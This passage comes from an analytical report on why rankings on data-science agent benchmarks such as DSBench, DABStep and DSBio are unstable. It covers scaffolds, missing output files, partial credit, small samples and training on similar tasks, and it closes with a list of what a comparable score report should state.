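In the real data, the reliability of rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems (a model together with its scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. About 97% of their runs come from nine other benchmarks, so the exact figures may not apply to the four discussed here. The formula does apply to DSGym. DSGym uses a single scaffold, which allows a fair comparison of systems but means that *s* is 1 when ranking the models themselves.

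### Formats and missing files

An agent can also do the analysis and still lose points because its answer has the wrong form. This may have happened to Claude on *DSBench*. Claude replied very slowly, but slowness alone doesn't explain its result, because Gemini 1.5 Pro took slightly longer and had the best score of any model without a scaffold, 31.55%.

AutoSDT-Coder-14B, a model trained to write code for scientific analysis, is a similar case. Xu and colleagues found that it answered 56.9% of DABStep's easy questions, slightly more than Qwen3-14B. On DataSciBench its success rate was 1.0%, against 32.4% for Qwen3-14B. Its DABStep result shows that it can load a file and compute something from it, so most of its failures on DataSciBench were probably due to trouble with the required output files or the scaffold's format.

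Missing files explain most of GPT-4's lead over GPT-4o on DSBench's modelling tasks. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 on analysis when both used AutoGen, but GPT-4 won on modelling, scoring 45.52 against 34.74 on the relative performance gap metric. GPT-4 submitted a usable file in 65 of 74 competitions and GPT-4o in 53. If a missing file counts as zero, GPT-4 averaged 51.8 and GPT-4o 48.5 in the competitions where they submitted a usable file, which reduces GPT-4's lead from nearly 11 points to about 3.

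Refusals have a similar effect, as when GPT-4o scored zero on DiscoveryBench without the data because it declined to guess.

### Partial credit and averages

Suppose each task has five checked steps, and one agent gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It scores 80% with partial credit but only 33% (0.8⁵) with all-or-nothing scoring, which requires every step to be right. Another agent solves 60% of the tasks perfectly and gets no credit on the rest, so it scores 60% under both methods. The first agent therefore ranks higher with partial credit and lower with all-or-nothing scoring.

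On DataSciBench, which of two models ranks higher can depend on whether the metric gives partial credit. Xu and colleagues found that SciDisco-14B completed more whole tasks than GPT-5 Mini, with a success rate of 56.2% against 45.9%. GPT-5 Mini was slightly ahead on the completion rate, which gives partial credit, by 63.4% to 61.0%. DataSciBench's overall score gives the completion rate thirteen times as much weight as the success rate, while DSBench's analysis score gives no partial credit.

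Even the way scores are averaged can reverse the ranking of two models. DSBench's challenges have between 3 and 50 questions each. The usual score is the share of all questions answered correctly, so the longest challenge counts almost 17 times as much as the shortest. *DSBench* also reports the average of the 38 challenge scores. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 leads GPT-4o on the share of questions answered correctly (26.39% to 23.82%) but trails it on the challenge average (21.82% to 22.65%), although both measures use the same answers.

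### Easy questions and small samples

DAEval has little room left to separate strong models, since the eleven larger entries in DSGym answered between 149 and 168 of its 181 questions correctly. On DABStep's hard questions, the same entries answered between 28 and 140 of 378 correctly. DABStep's easy questions use the same files and scoring as the hard ones, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 at high effort both answered 53 of the 72 easy questions correctly.

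DSBio has the opposite problem. Its questions are hard enough, but there are only 90 of them, and a single answer separates the top two models. The 95% margin of error for Kimi K2's 43.3% is

1.96 × √(0.433 × 0.567 / 90) ≈ 0.102

or about 10 points either way, so Kimi K2's true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 54%. Detecting a true difference of 5 points between two models near 40% would take roughly 1,500 questions for each model, if the aim is to succeed four times out of five. If both models answer the same questions and disagree on only a fifth of them, about 620 would do. DSBio, DAEval, QRData and DABStep all fall short of that.

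The same problem occurs on larger benchmarks when the leading systems have close scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* compared 29 pairs of neighbouring systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and could not separate any pair.

A small sample can also contain an unusual mix of questions. DSBio has 58 questions on single cells, 21 on genetics and 11 on spatial data. GPT-4o got 24 single-cell questions and 5 spatial questions right, about as many as the leaders, but only one genetics question. Both Claude models got seven genetics questions right. If GPT-4o had done the same, it would have scored 40% overall and tied for third place. On a biology benchmark without genetics, it would have looked like one of the strongest models in the table.

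On DSBench, GPT-4o's best set-up also depends on which questions are used. People attempted ten of the challenges, which contain 104 questions, judging by the agents' percentages. On these, GPT-4o scored 33.65% with Code Interpreter, 31.73% with AutoGen and 23.08% without a scaffold. Code Interpreter was the best of the three set-ups on this sample but the worst on the full benchmark. *DSBench* describes performance on the two as similar, which is broadly true, but someone who ran only the sample would have chosen the wrong scaffold.

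### Training on similar tasks

A model may rank high on one benchmark because it was trained on very similar tasks. One example is Qwen3-4B, a small model that Nie and colleagues trained on worked analyses. To create the analyses, they gave an agent a sample question from QRData or DABStep with its data files, and had it write a different question and solve it by running code. They then generated worked solutions in new runs. A language model checked each question and solution, and a filter removed questions that only reworded the sample. Of 3,700 candidate questions, 2,000 question-and-solution pairs remained.

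| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRData (source of samples) | 45.27 | 59.36 | 61.35 | 88% |
| DABStep hard (source of samples) | 2.9 | 33.07 | 37.04 | 88% |
| DAEval | 64.47 | 86.19 | 91.71 | 80% |
| DSBio | 6.67 | 21.11 | 42.22 | 41% |

The training had some general benefit, since the model improved on DAEval and DSBio without seeing samples from either. But it went from 11 to 125 correct answers on DABStep's hard questions, putting it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, while on DSBio it remained behind every large model. All of DABStep's questions use one company's files, so the model had practised on the fee table and manual it needed for the test.

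Nie and colleagues state in their abstract that the small model outperforms GPT-4o on standardised analysis benchmarks. In their table, it does so only on DABStep. GPT-4o leads by about 1 point on QRData, 6 on DAEval and 12 on DSBio. The small model has the higher plain average over QRData, DAEval and the two parts of DABStep, at 64.1 to 58.4, but only because of its DABStep results.

DataMind-7B, another small model trained for data analysis, scored 85.79% on DAEval, about 35 points more than Qwen2.5-7B, an untuned model of the same size. On DABStep's hard questions, both scored 2.38%. Training in data analysis doesn't automatically help with DABStep, which makes it more likely that the 4B model's large gain there depended on familiar material.

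DeepAnalyze-8B's results complicate this explanation. The model scored 32.80% on the hard questions, although Zhang, Fan and colleagues made its practice tasks from other database collections, such as Spider and BIRD. On DABStep as a whole, it scored 15.34% after training only on single skills such as reasoning and writing code, 30.66% after training only on complete tasks, and 38.88% after both stages. Practice at completing long tasks may therefore explain much of the 4B model's gain too. Testing both models on new questions about a different company's fee rules would help separate skill from familiarity.

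Skill at one kind of task doesn't carry over fully to another. In Xu and colleagues' results, DeepAnalyze-8B ranked first of twelve on DABStep's hard questions, but only fifth on DiscoveryBench and sixth on DataSciBench. SciDisco-14B, which was trained to test scientific hypotheses, ranked first on DiscoveryBench but scored 9.3% on DABStep's hard questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task it was trained on.

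### What a comparable report of a score must state

Most of these causes don't appear in a leaderboard that lists only a model and a score. A reader needs seven pieces of information to judge whether two scores are comparable. The table gives them for GPT-4o's result on DSBench's analysis questions.

| Item | GPT-4o on DSBench analysis |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | gpt-4o-2024-05-13, always choosing the most likely next word |
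| Scaffold | AutoGen, running code locally |
| Questions | All 466, from 38 challenges |
| Judge | GPT-4o |
| Number of runs | One |
| Score and 95% interval | 34.1%, from 29.8% to 38.4% if the questions are independent |
| No-data baseline | None published |

The settings reported with a score should include the reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 won medals in 22.73% of the MLE-bench Lite contests at high effort and in 13.64% with no extra reasoning. On DSBio, high effort gained it one more correct answer. Hardy and colleagues treat each effort level as a separate model, which is sensible for leaderboards too.

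The interval in the table is too narrow because questions about the same challenge aren't independent. If the correlation between answers within a challenge were 0.2, the margin would grow from about 4 points to about 8. Repeating the run would not reduce this part of the uncertainty, since it would use the same 38 challenges, but it would show how much the agent's answers vary between attempts.

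Human baselines also depend on which questions are included. DSBench reports that people scored 64.06%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of the 104 questions in their ten challenges. It would match 41 out of 64, so people may have answered only some of the questions.

Publishing the result for every question would help even more than a careful summary. Other researchers could then drop questions with faulty answer keys, compare two agents on exactly the same questions, or recalculate a score with each challenge weighted equally. The study of scaffolds in *Coding Agents Have Converged* was possible because public SWE-bench submissions include results for each task.

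Someone who wants to know which model is best at data work in general should also test on more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that dividing the same number of tasks among nine benchmarks instead of using one would raise the reliability of rankings across varied tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. By that reasoning, running fifty questions from each of several data-science benchmarks in two or three scaffolds would be a better use of money than running all 450 questions in DABStep.
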